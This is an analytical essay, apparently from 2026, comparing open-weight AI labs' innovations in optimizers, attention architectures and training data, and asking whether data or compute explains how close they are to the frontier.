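AdamW, long the standard optimizer, sets the size of each weight's update separately. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once and evens it out, so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024 to train the small models in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Nobody knew whether Muon would work on large models until Moonshot tried it. In early 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of nearly 2. In larger runs, the scores that attention heads give to pairs of tokens sometimes grew out of control. Moonshot's fix, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each head after every training step. If that score S exceeds a limit L, MuonClip multiplies the weights that produce queries and the weights that produce keys by √(L/S). With a limit of 100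 and a score of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100.

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The optimizer it built on, Muon, came from a hobbyists' competition, so ByteByteGo gives Moonshot too much credit in saying that it invented a new one. But scaling Muon to a trillion parameters was a real advance, and Moonshot could not have made it with a small experiment.

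GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in February 2024, simplifies reinforcement learning. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well each attempt will go. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in four succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure's is −0.58, so training makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. DeepSeek used GRPO to raise the MATH score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain came from adding reinforcement learning. GRPO's benefit over PPO is mostly the memory and compute it saves by not needing the second network.

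### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table shows how these parts came together in four flagship models. Its expert counts leave out shared experts.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | MLA |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | MLA |
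| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8 of 256 | MLA with sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | KDA in 69 layers, MLA in 24 |

Kimi K2's architecture is very close to DeepSeek-V3's, with the same number of layers, the same form of attention and the same arrangement of small and shared experts. Moonshot increased the number of experts by half and cut the attention heads in each layer from 128 to 64. In its experiments, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but it would raise the computation needed to run the model at 128,000 tokens by 83%. The main addition was the MuonClip optimizer.

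GLM-5 borrows more from DeepSeek's models than from K2. Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 used grouped-query attention, but for GLM-5 Zhipu switched to MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention. Zhipu also added Slime, a reinforcement learning system that keeps more of the hardware busy. It found that MLA performed worse than grouped-query attention when trained with Muon, and closed the gap by applying Muon to each attention head separately. Moonshot lists a similar technique, Per-Head Muon, among K3's features. Moonshot may have taken the idea from Zhipu or found it independently.

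K3 changed much more. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by engineers who write software for running models, says K3's architecture broke most of their software's assumptions. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Both descriptions are fair, because the design was unusual for a flagship but Moonshot had already tried most of it on Kimi Linear, which has 1/58 as many parameters.

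Raschka says the one new component compared with Kimi Linear is LatentMoE, which came from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. LatentMoE shrinks each token's data to half its width before sending it to the experts, which usually sit on different chips. Sending half-width data to sixteen experts takes the same traffic between chips as sending full-width data to K2's eight, so Moonshot could double the number of active experts without adding traffic.

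K3 also has attention residuals, which Moonshot had published separately. In an ordinary Transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. With attention residuals, a layer can give more weight to the outputs of some earlier blocks of layers than to others. Chen and colleagues report a compute multiplier of 1.25, and Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

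Moonshot kept full attention in K3's 24 MLA layers even though DeepSeek and Zhipu had moved to sparse attention. According to Chen and colleagues, Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su said the company hadn't found a better design and didn't want to change too many things at once. Chen and colleagues expected future models such as Kimi K4 to replace MLA. Moonshot replaced it sooner, in K3.1 Pro, which keeps all 69 KDA layers and uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24.

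Zhipu had already combined Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026. That model also uses a DeepSeek method for widening the connections between layers. Moonshot itself combined KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention about two months later. The American company Fireworks reused K3's whole architecture in its model Ember-1 (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*).

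### Cheaper to run, or more capable?

Most of these inventions make models more efficient to run, especially on long texts. MLA, sparse attention and KDA all do this, and Raschka sees the same aim in most of K3's new components. He names attention residuals as the exception. Muon and small experts are also exceptions, because they let a lab reach a lower loss with the same training compute.

Moonshot says in its K3 launch post that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. That figure combines gains from architecture, training methods and data, and Moonshot doesn't give separate figures for each. If attention residuals contributed their full factor of 1.25 and the gains are independent, everything else together contributed a factor of 2, and some unknown part of that came from data.

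Moonshot's models between K2 and K3 better show how much can change without a new architecture. LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* says that K2.7 Code has the same architecture as K2.6, with a trillion parameters and 384 experts. The original K2, released almost a year earlier, had the same dimensions. K2.7 Code scored 62.0 on Moonshot's in-house coding test, up from 50.9 for K2.6, and used about 30% fewer thinking tokens. Training done after the original K2, and the data used in it, must account for nearly all of that progress.

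K3 then scored 72.9 on the same in-house test, according to its model card. K3 has a new architecture, but its gain was about as large as the previous release's gain without one. On ProgramBench, K3 gained 24 points, compared with 5 for the previous release, on a far more generous scale than the one Amazon used. But K3 also has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.7 Code, so neither gain can be credited entirely to its architecture.

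Reducing the compute needed to run a model can still raise its capability indirectly. Agents work with long contexts. In the coding sessions Chen and colleagues recorded, the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. If a new form of attention halves the compute needed for each attempt in reinforcement learning, the lab can run twice as many attempts with the same compute. According to codepointer, Moonshot used the compute it saved through K3's attention design and related engineering for reinforcement learning in 51 million virtual computers.

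More efficient attention matters most to a lab that is short of chips. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Chips that are serving customers can't train the next model, so more efficient attention frees compute for training, though the lab still needs good tasks to train on.

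### Do these labs only recombine?

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced, are the best evidence that the biggest ideas come from outside the non-frontier labs. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. It released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at almost the same time.

Reproducing o1 still took original work. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, but it had hidden the model's reasoning and had not published its training method. DeepSeek was the first to publish a method that worked, and it was very simple. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. V3's pretraining corpus may have contained some text written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek's method worked well enough for many other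 labs to adopt it.

Adoption by competitors is also good evidence that the smaller inventions are real, because a lab that changes its architecture risks a failed training run and wouldn't do so just to follow a trend. Of the 24 models in Raschka's count that use MLA or a close variant, DeepSeek made five. The other 19 come from eight developers, including Mistral in France and Sarvam in India. Zhipu, Tencent and Moonshot have adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Zhipu then found a way to reuse the indexer's selections across several layers, and Tencent uses that too.

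However, none of these inventions gave developers a new quantity to scale up, as reasoning models did. Muon and attention residuals use training compute more efficiently, but the reported gains are a factor of 2 or less. Mixture of experts may do more, because its advantage seems to grow with compute, but that idea came from Google. KDA comes closest to providing a new quantity to scale, since it changes how computing requirements grow as texts get longer. But long context was already an established goal. Google had announced a model with a million-token context in February 2024, more than two years before K3.

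As far as outsiders can tell, open-weight labs have invented new components but no new paradigms. Closed labs publish almost nothing about their architectures, so OpenAI or Anthropic may have been using something like MLA before DeepSeek described it. Closed labs can also adopt anything that DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes, while those two have to guess at what the closed labs do.

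## What do the labs' own reports show about the role of data?

Ai2 has disclosed more about Olmo 3 than other labs have about any comparably capable model. It released the model in November 2025 in two versions, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and published the training data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Outsiders can therefore change one dataset and retrain from a nearby checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

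### Olmo 3

Ai2 trained the base models on three corpora in turn. The first had about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific PDFs. The second, for mid-training, had 100 billion tokens and was richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The third added long documents.

To choose the mid-training data, the team tested each candidate dataset by briefly training a pretrained model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text. They compared the result with a model given only web text. They then put the datasets that helped into trial versions of the full 100-billion-token mixture, which could reveal conflicts between datasets that the separate tests missed.

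Ai2's Olmo 3 performs about as well as comparable open-weight models trained on six times as many tokens, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3, which trained on 36 trillion. For two 32-billion-parameter models, that means six times as much pretraining compute, but a compute multiplier of 6 would overstate the benefit of Ai2's corpus. Qwen3 32B trained on more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, over 50 times the usual rule of 20, and by that point extra tokens help less than extra parameters would. By DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, a lab that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens would need only about four times as much compute to get the same improvement in loss.

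Teacher models account for some of what remains. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated much of the reasoning in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples. Ai2 then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one from Qwen3-32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, to make it favour the larger model's answers. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the pairs improved it. QwQ and Qwen3 are Alibaba models, so Olmo 3 came close to an Alibaba model partly by learning from Alibaba models. The sixfold saving doesn't count the tokens used to train them.

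Ai2 also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on a teacher model's solutions. Even those versions learned partly from other models, because the mid-training corpus contains reasoning that other models wrote. Measuring the teachers' full contribution would require training a model with their text removed from every stage. A well-funded outsider could do that with Olmo 3, but with very few other models.

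### Trinity Large

Trinity Large is the best-known case of a small company buying its data curation. Its developer, Arcee AI, is an American start-up that had never pretrained a model before 2025. The model has about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its training data came from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. DatologyAI's account of the project is a case study written to attract customers.

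According to DatologyAI, the corpus had 20 trillion tokens in three phases. Twelve trillion were curated web text and more than 8 trillion were synthetic. The synthetic text was mostly rewritten from existing text and covered web prose, code, mathematics, reasoning and several languages. Arcee used about 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. Training on them took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Arcee said the whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data and its smaller Trinity models.

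The 6ND figure leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. DatologyAI generated that text on clusters of up to 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips but doesn't give the size of the model it used. If the model had 8 billion parameters, generating 8 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth as much as training Trinity Large, plus the compute needed to process the original texts.

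DatologyAI reports that the reasoning version, Trinity Large Thinking, scored 88.0 on Tau2-Airline, a simulated customer-service test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.5. It came second to Opus 4.6 on the 2025 AIME, with 96.3, and on PinchBench, a test of agents, with 91.9. These are good scores for a model with 13 billion active parameters, but DatologyAI sells the data and chose which scores to feature.

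The case study can't show how much the data contributed to Trinity Large's scores compared with the architecture, post-training and compute, because nobody has published a version of the model trained on an ordinary public corpus. DatologyAI argues that data quality compounds, because each generation of Arcee's models had better data and improved disproportionately. But the generations also differed in almost everything else. The first, AFM-4.5B, was a dense model trained on 8 trillion tokens. Trinity Large is a mixture of experts with nearly three times as many active parameters, and it was trained with about six times as much compute.

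The tokenizer would also complicate a comparison with a control model trained on different data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom vocabulary of 200,000 tokens that Arcee built from about 10 billion tokens of text, most of it from the pretraining corpus. The control model would have to either keep that tokenizer, which suits DatologyAI's data, or use a new one, so that both the tokenizer and the data changed.

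A control at full scale would cost millions of dollars, but a smaller one could cost less. Trinity Nano, the smallest model in the family, has about 800 million active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the same model on public data instead would take less than 4% of the compute used for Trinity Large. This would measure the value of the data only for a small model, but it would be better evidence than a comparison with other companies' models.

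The closest available evidence is DatologyAI's earlier work on its synthetic corpus, *BeyondWeb*. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion BeyondWeb tokens beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of Cosmopedia tokens, using three eighths of the compute. But Cosmopedia was the weaker of the two public synthetic corpora in the study. To improve Trinity, a curated corpus would have had to beat the best one Arcee could have downloaded for free.

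### A cleaner test, with images

In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (May 2026), DatologyAI ran a properly controlled test of data curation on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its researchers joined a Qwen3 language model to an existing image encoder and trained two versions of the pair, each on 25 billion tokens. One version trained on about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of images with questions and answers, and the other trained on DatologyAI's curated version of the same collection. Both versions had the same architecture and training recipe.

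Data curation raised language models' average score on 20 public tests by 13.0 percentage points with 1 billion parameters, 11.7 with 2 billion, and 14.0 with 4 billion, so the gain showed no consistent decline with size over that range. Random variation can't explain the gain. Scores for individual skills varied between repeated runs by a standard deviation of 2.47 points with the original data and 0.82 with the curated data.

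The researchers also separated the tests that had guided their curation from those that had not. This allows a rough measure of benchmark targeting within a single experiment:

| Tests | Number | Original data | Curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided the curation | 11 | 55.1 | 70.5 | 15.4 |
| The same, without locating objects | 7 | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| Did not guide the curation | 9 | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |

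Well over half of the total gain came from four tests of locating objects in an image. Models evidently learned that skill badly from the original collection, and DatologyAI generated data for the skills it chose to target. The average gain on the other sixteen tests was still large, at about 6 points, and scores rose on all nine tests that played no part in the curation. One of the nine, BLINK, requires comparing several images. Its score rose by 3.1 points even though none of the training examples required such comparisons.

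This is good evidence that data alone can make a large difference, including on tests the curation didn't target, but weaker evidence about how a small lab could reach the frontier. DatologyAI says its 2-billion-parameter model came within 1.8 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B with about 87 times less compute. It calls such results "near-frontier", but the frontier here is that of very small models. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 2-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 87 times that is 2.6 × 10²². Pretraining a language model of that size on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take more than ten times the larger figure, so the comparison must leave out the language pretraining that both models inherited from Alibaba.

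The curated collection also contains new synthetic examples, some general and some written for particular skills. The experiment changed only the data, but it didn't separate the benefit of choosing examples well from the benefit of adding text that another model wrote. A lab without access to a good model for generating text might gain much less.

### Nemotron 3

Nvidia publishes more training data than any other large company, which makes commercial sense because it sells chips to companies that train models. For the Nemotron 3 family, it promised to release the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. It pretrained the smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on 25 trillion tokens, including over 3 trillion that were new since the previous generation.

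Nemotron 3 Nano is more accurate than its predecessor while using less than half as many active parameters per token. But Nvidia changed the data, moved to a mixture of experts and expanded reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't show how much the new tokens contributed. Nvidia's most useful evidence on data is still the mid-training experiment by Singhal and colleagues, which had a control.

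The largest member, Nemotron 3 Ultra, shows that public data and a respected design can still leave a model far from the frontier. Moonshot adopted one of its components for Kimi K3. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, against 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and none of those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It did much better on GDPval-AA, which grades professional documents, scoring 78.7 against Kimi's 89.0. This uneven gap suggests that the cause lies more in the later stages of training, where labs teach a model to work as an agent, than in the pretraining corpus. Nemotron may also have lost some points because Amazon set it up poorly.

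### Beam

Reflection has disclosed an unusual amount about Beam, the model it released in October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its size as 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and breaks down the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining:

| Type of text | Unique tokens | Tokens trained on | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 1.5 |
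| Web in other languages | 1.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.6 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 2.1 |
| Other | 0.2 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 0.8 |

Code and technical text make up 46% of the unique tokens but 59% of the tokens Beam trained on, because Reflection repeated them more often. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, which is two and a half times the compute used for Trinity Large and somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

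For Beam's web text, Reflection started with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, of which 97 billion remained after it removed exact duplicates. It sorted the pages by subject before filtering them because it had found that standard rules discard too much technical text, as Li and colleagues also found when they built CuraWeb. The standard rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of each of Beam's finished web collections on mathematics, code and science, a total of 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the unique text. This figure does not measure how much worse Beam would have been without that text.

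Reflection's way of testing changes is more informative for the question of data against design, because it put both through the same trial. It trained a "ladder" of models with between 300 million and 6 billion active parameters and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss on held-out text, C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. To calculate a compute multiplier for each new data mixture or design, Reflection read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. It treated multipliers within 5% of 1 as noise, and accepted a change only if the change helped reliably at several sizes without hurting stability or test scores. It also shrank every dataset in proportion to the length of the run, so that small models repeated their data as often as Beam would.

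Reflection found that models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful signal. The largest runs in Patel and Han's comparison of old and new corpora used models with roughly 290 million parameters. Reflection was looking for gains of a few per cent, and noise that could hide such gains is far too small to explain Patel and Han's multiplier of 12.0. But Reflection's finding is another reason to doubt that the exact figure holds for larger models.

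Reflection has therefore made the kind of measurement that could show, at a realistic scale, how much of a model's improvement comes from data and how much from design. It also sometimes trained a larger model with several accepted changes combined, which would reveal the interactions that Patel and Han found. The main limitation is that the trials judged changes by loss on Reflection's own collections of code and web pages, so they favor a corpus that resembles those collections and may undervalue one that teaches a model to reason.

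Beam's architecture largely combines existing techniques. Reflection took small experts and a method for balancing them from DeepSeek, and grouped-query attention from Google. In five out of six layers, each token attends only to the 512 most recent tokens, which is also an established technique. Reflection's own additions, such as rescaling the signal passed from layer to layer, mostly keep training stable.

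Reflection used at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours for Beam's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Pretraining took under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 of them. During reinforcement learning, the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in software engineering, command-line work, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, professional work and general tool use. Its scores were still rising as Reflection added compute. This supports two of the rival explanations, data and compute, because the model needed both the tasks and enough chips to attempt them so many times.

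Despite this detail, an outsider can't rebuild the corpus. Reflection hasn't released its program for extracting text from web pages, and it describes the models that graded the pages only as internally configured, so it is unclear whose judgement shaped the selection. According to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026), the weights came with templates for fine-tuning, tools for measuring the effects of customisation, a small companion model that speeds up Beam's output, and configurations for running it. These help people adapt Beam, but they don't let anyone test what its pretraining data contributed.

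Beam is also some way from the frontier. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that neither Beam nor Meta's Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, based on Reflection's and Meta's own scores. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Beam scored 26.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro is based on, has more than four times as many active parameters as Beam, so compute could account for much of that difference.

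### Ergo, Muse Spark Open and Inkling

Amazon's announcement of Ergo concentrates on scores, speed and price. Amazon says only one thing about the training data, that it excluded the data behind its held-out test tasks. This helps in judging the scores, but Amazon doesn't say what was in the corpus, how large it was or whether other models wrote part of it.

Even Ergo's size is uncertain. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives 1.1 trillion parameters, citing TechCrunch, while Amazon's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, lists 598 billion. The page also lists a 4-bit number format, which packs two parameters into each byte. If the site counts each byte as one parameter, both figures could be right. Neither is enough to estimate the training compute without the number of active parameters and training tokens.

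Meta reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens, and that it had extra safety training. The release post doesn't mention the training corpus, the number of training tokens or the compute. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 28.1%, barely above Beam, which has little more than half as many active parameters. Muse Spark Open led by more on DeepSWE, 56.6% to 42.0%. Better data could explain why Beam comes so close on Amazon's tasks, but so could longer training, and checking would require knowing how many tokens Meta trained on.

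Meta is more explicit about the data that Muse Spark Open might produce. Lambert notes that the licence's conditions cover the model's outputs and anything derived from them, which makes it legally unclear whether other developers can safely use the model to write synthetic data. If Meta wants to limit distillation from its open-weight models, it presumably thinks their outputs are useful to competitors.

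Thinking Machines, by contrast, is publicly known to have used Kimi K2.5's outputs to start Inkling's fine-tuning, so distillation played a part. How large a part is unclear, because later reinforcement learning may have replaced much of what the model first learned from Kimi. A newer and presumably smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 51.3% on Amazon's held-out software tasks, above GLM-5.3 at 44.3%. Outsiders can't trace how much of that progress came from Thinking Machines' own data, because the lab hasn't published its training examples.

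### Where the evidence runs out

Few developers do even as much as Reflection. Mozilla found in August 2026, before Beam, Muse Spark Open and Ergo were released, that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe. The analysis must also have left out models such as Olmo 3, whose makers publish their data, so it describes the well-known releases and not every open model.

Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a permissive licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. These licences cover what users may do with the weights but give no information about how the developers made them.

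Amazon's held-out software tasks make it possible to set disclosure beside performance for four American models:

| Model | Score | What the developer has disclosed about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | That it excluded data from Amazon's held-out tests |
| Muse Spark Open | 28.1% | Nothing in the release post |
| Beam | 26.4% | Size, mixture, repetition and filtering, but not the corpus |
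| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1% | Much of the corpus, with the recipe |

Outsiders are least able to check the contribution of data to the models nearest the frontier. Four models are too few to establish a rule, though, and Beam and Muse Spark Open score almost the same despite very different levels of disclosure. The contribution of data is also hard to check for the Chinese leaders, since Moonshot's efficiency figure for Kimi K3 doesn't separate data from design.

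DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their architectures in detail and let competitors copy them, but they keep their training data private. A lab that owed its position mainly to its data would do this, since anyone could train on a published corpus. But a lab might also keep ordinary data private because it includes copyrighted books, because contracts with data suppliers forbid sharing it, or because publishing it would reveal how much of the text came from Claude or GPT.

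A developer could let outsiders measure the value of its data without releasing it. Reflection, for example, could train one of the smaller models on its ladder again, this time on a public corpus such as Nemotron-CC, and publish both sets of scores. For a model with a billion active parameters and Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, the second run would take about 0.2% of Beam's pretraining compute.

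## Can better data make up for less compute?

Open-weight labs could also be close to the frontier simply because they have enough compute. Testing this requires knowing how much compute they have, which few disclose.

MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put MiniMax's spending on research compute at $141 million in the year to September 2025 and Zhipu's at $216 million in the year to June 2025. They estimate OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 35 times MiniMax's figure and 23 times Zhipu's.

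Final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In dollars, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on final runs as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Zhipu. A lab that learns what works from other labs should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but it falls to roughly 12%, about the same as Zhipu's, when MiniMax's Hailuo video models are excluded.

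Chinese labs can also put more of their compute into training because they have had fewer customers to serve, as Lambert points out in Interconnects. That advantage shrinks as a lab gains customers, as it did for Moonshot after Kimi K3's launch.

### Training compute, model by model

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of its figure for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is speculative. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute to teach it to reason. Ordinary progress explains part of the difference, since GPT-4o came out about seven months before DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, seven months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of almost 4.

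Newer open-weight models have used more compute than R1. The table gives estimates of pretraining compute from the 6ND formula, with token counts from the labs' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The estimates for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use an assumed 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the usual range for recent open-weight models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
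|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 15–40 trillion (assumed) | 3.6–9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15–40 trillion (assumed) | 9.4–25 × 10²⁴ |

These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which took more chip-hours than pretraining for Reflection's Beam. If the assumed range for K3 is right, its pretraining took three to eight times as much compute as K2's did a year earlier. Even the top of K3's range is below the speculative figure for o1, which is almost two years older.

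Moonshot thinks open-weight labs need to scale up in this way. According to genaiassembling, the company argues in K3's technical report that these labs spent two years expanding reinforcement learning and thinking time while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected the labs to converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed models if they kept refining base models of that size.

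K3 also allows a rough comparison of how much compute and everything else contributed to pretraining. Compute rose by a factor of 3 to 8 between K2 and K3, and Moonshot reported an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 55% to 70% of the combined increase, and data accounts for an unknown part of the rest.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is better evidence of efficiency. Its pretraining took less compute than Epoch AI estimates for R1, yet DeepSeek reports that the V4 Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later relative of R1, on most tests. V4 Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2. DeepSeek changed the training data, the attention design and the optimizer between the two models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the data.

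### Who gains from a better corpus

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that an efficiency gain narrows the gap between two labs only if it helps the lab with less compute more. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a better corpus has a compute multiplier of 4. The table shows how much compute each lab would have needed to do as well with the old corpus.

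| Who has the better corpus | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Follower only | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Leader only | 400 | 10 | 40 |

Anyone can use published curation methods such as Nvidia's Nemotron-CC or Marin's Datakit, so by themselves they don't narrow a tenfold gap. But if the leader already has an equally good private corpus, publication helps the follower a great deal, cutting the gap from 40-fold to tenfold. Open curation research can therefore explain why small labs are no further behind than their compute implies, but not why they would be closer.

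One possible exception is that filtering seems to help large models less than small ones, as Mohri and colleagues found. If the same corpus had a multiplier of 4 in the follower's small run but only 3 in the leader's large one, the gap would shrink from a factor of 10 to 7.5. But a richer lab can widen the gap by buying expert-written examples and training environments that the follower can't afford.

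A follower could also find better data or methods before the leader does. Ho sees some reason to expect this, since a lab short of compute has to be efficient, and a failed experiment at its scale costs less than one at the leader's. The Decoder makes a similar point about Mooncake, a software system that Moonshot built in-house when chips were scarce. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks the richer labs are more likely to innovate faster.

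He concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference. Even distillation, which comes closest to meeting his condition, probably reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. His argument is weakest on private data, because no published measurement rules out that Moonshot's corpus is better than Anthropic's. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain for K3, but over its own earlier model rather than a rival's.

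### The lag that a tenfold gap would produce

A large gap in compute doesn't have to mean a long lag. Suppose the follower uses the same methods and data as the leader but has R times less compute. Suppose also that efficiency improves by a factor e each year and the leader's training compute grows by a factor g. The follower is then as good as the leader was t years ago, where

t = log R / log(eg)

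With R = 10, Ho's best guess of e = 10, and a leader that quadruples its training compute each year, the lag t is about seven and a half months. That is between open-weight models' lags on public tests and their longer lags on private tests. On these assumptions, a lab can stay within a year of the frontier without any special advantage in data, as long as it keeps up with the improvements that other labs are also making.

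The result depends heavily on e, which Ho can place only between 2 and 50. With the same growth in compute, those values give lags of about 13 and 5 months, respectively. The formula also assumes that new methods reach the follower immediately. If they take three months to spread, the follower would have to make up that time some other way, such as distillation, to keep the same lag.

The same reasoning may explain why the leading American labs have not pulled further ahead. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, finds this surprising and wonders whether the logarithmic relationship between compute and performance is the reason. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, a lab with 10 units of compute leads a lab with 1 unit by as much as a lab with 1,000 leads a lab with 100, so the gap in scores grows only if the ratio between the labs' compute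 grows.

Ho tentatively guesses that the overall ratio has stayed about the same, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. He thinks a stable ratio is why the capability gap hasn't changed much either. If he is right, Lambert's observation fits the compute explanation, but his guess rests on very incomplete data about labs' budgets.

Not everyone agrees that the capability gap is stable. Ho quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) finds that the trend depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's trend is steepest, at 25 points a year, ahead of Zhipu at 16 and OpenAI and Moonshot at about 14.

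It would be hard to explain faster progress with less compute by compute alone. But scaling01 lists several other possible causes, including distillation, training aimed at well-known tests, and the comparison's focus on the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. Labs behind the frontier also have an easier task, because work at the frontier shows them which directions are worth pursuing.

### Rich labs behind a poor one

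Amazon and Meta have far more money and chips than Moonshot, yet their open-weight models generally score below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on public tests. Compute therefore can't be the only thing that determines how well a model scores.

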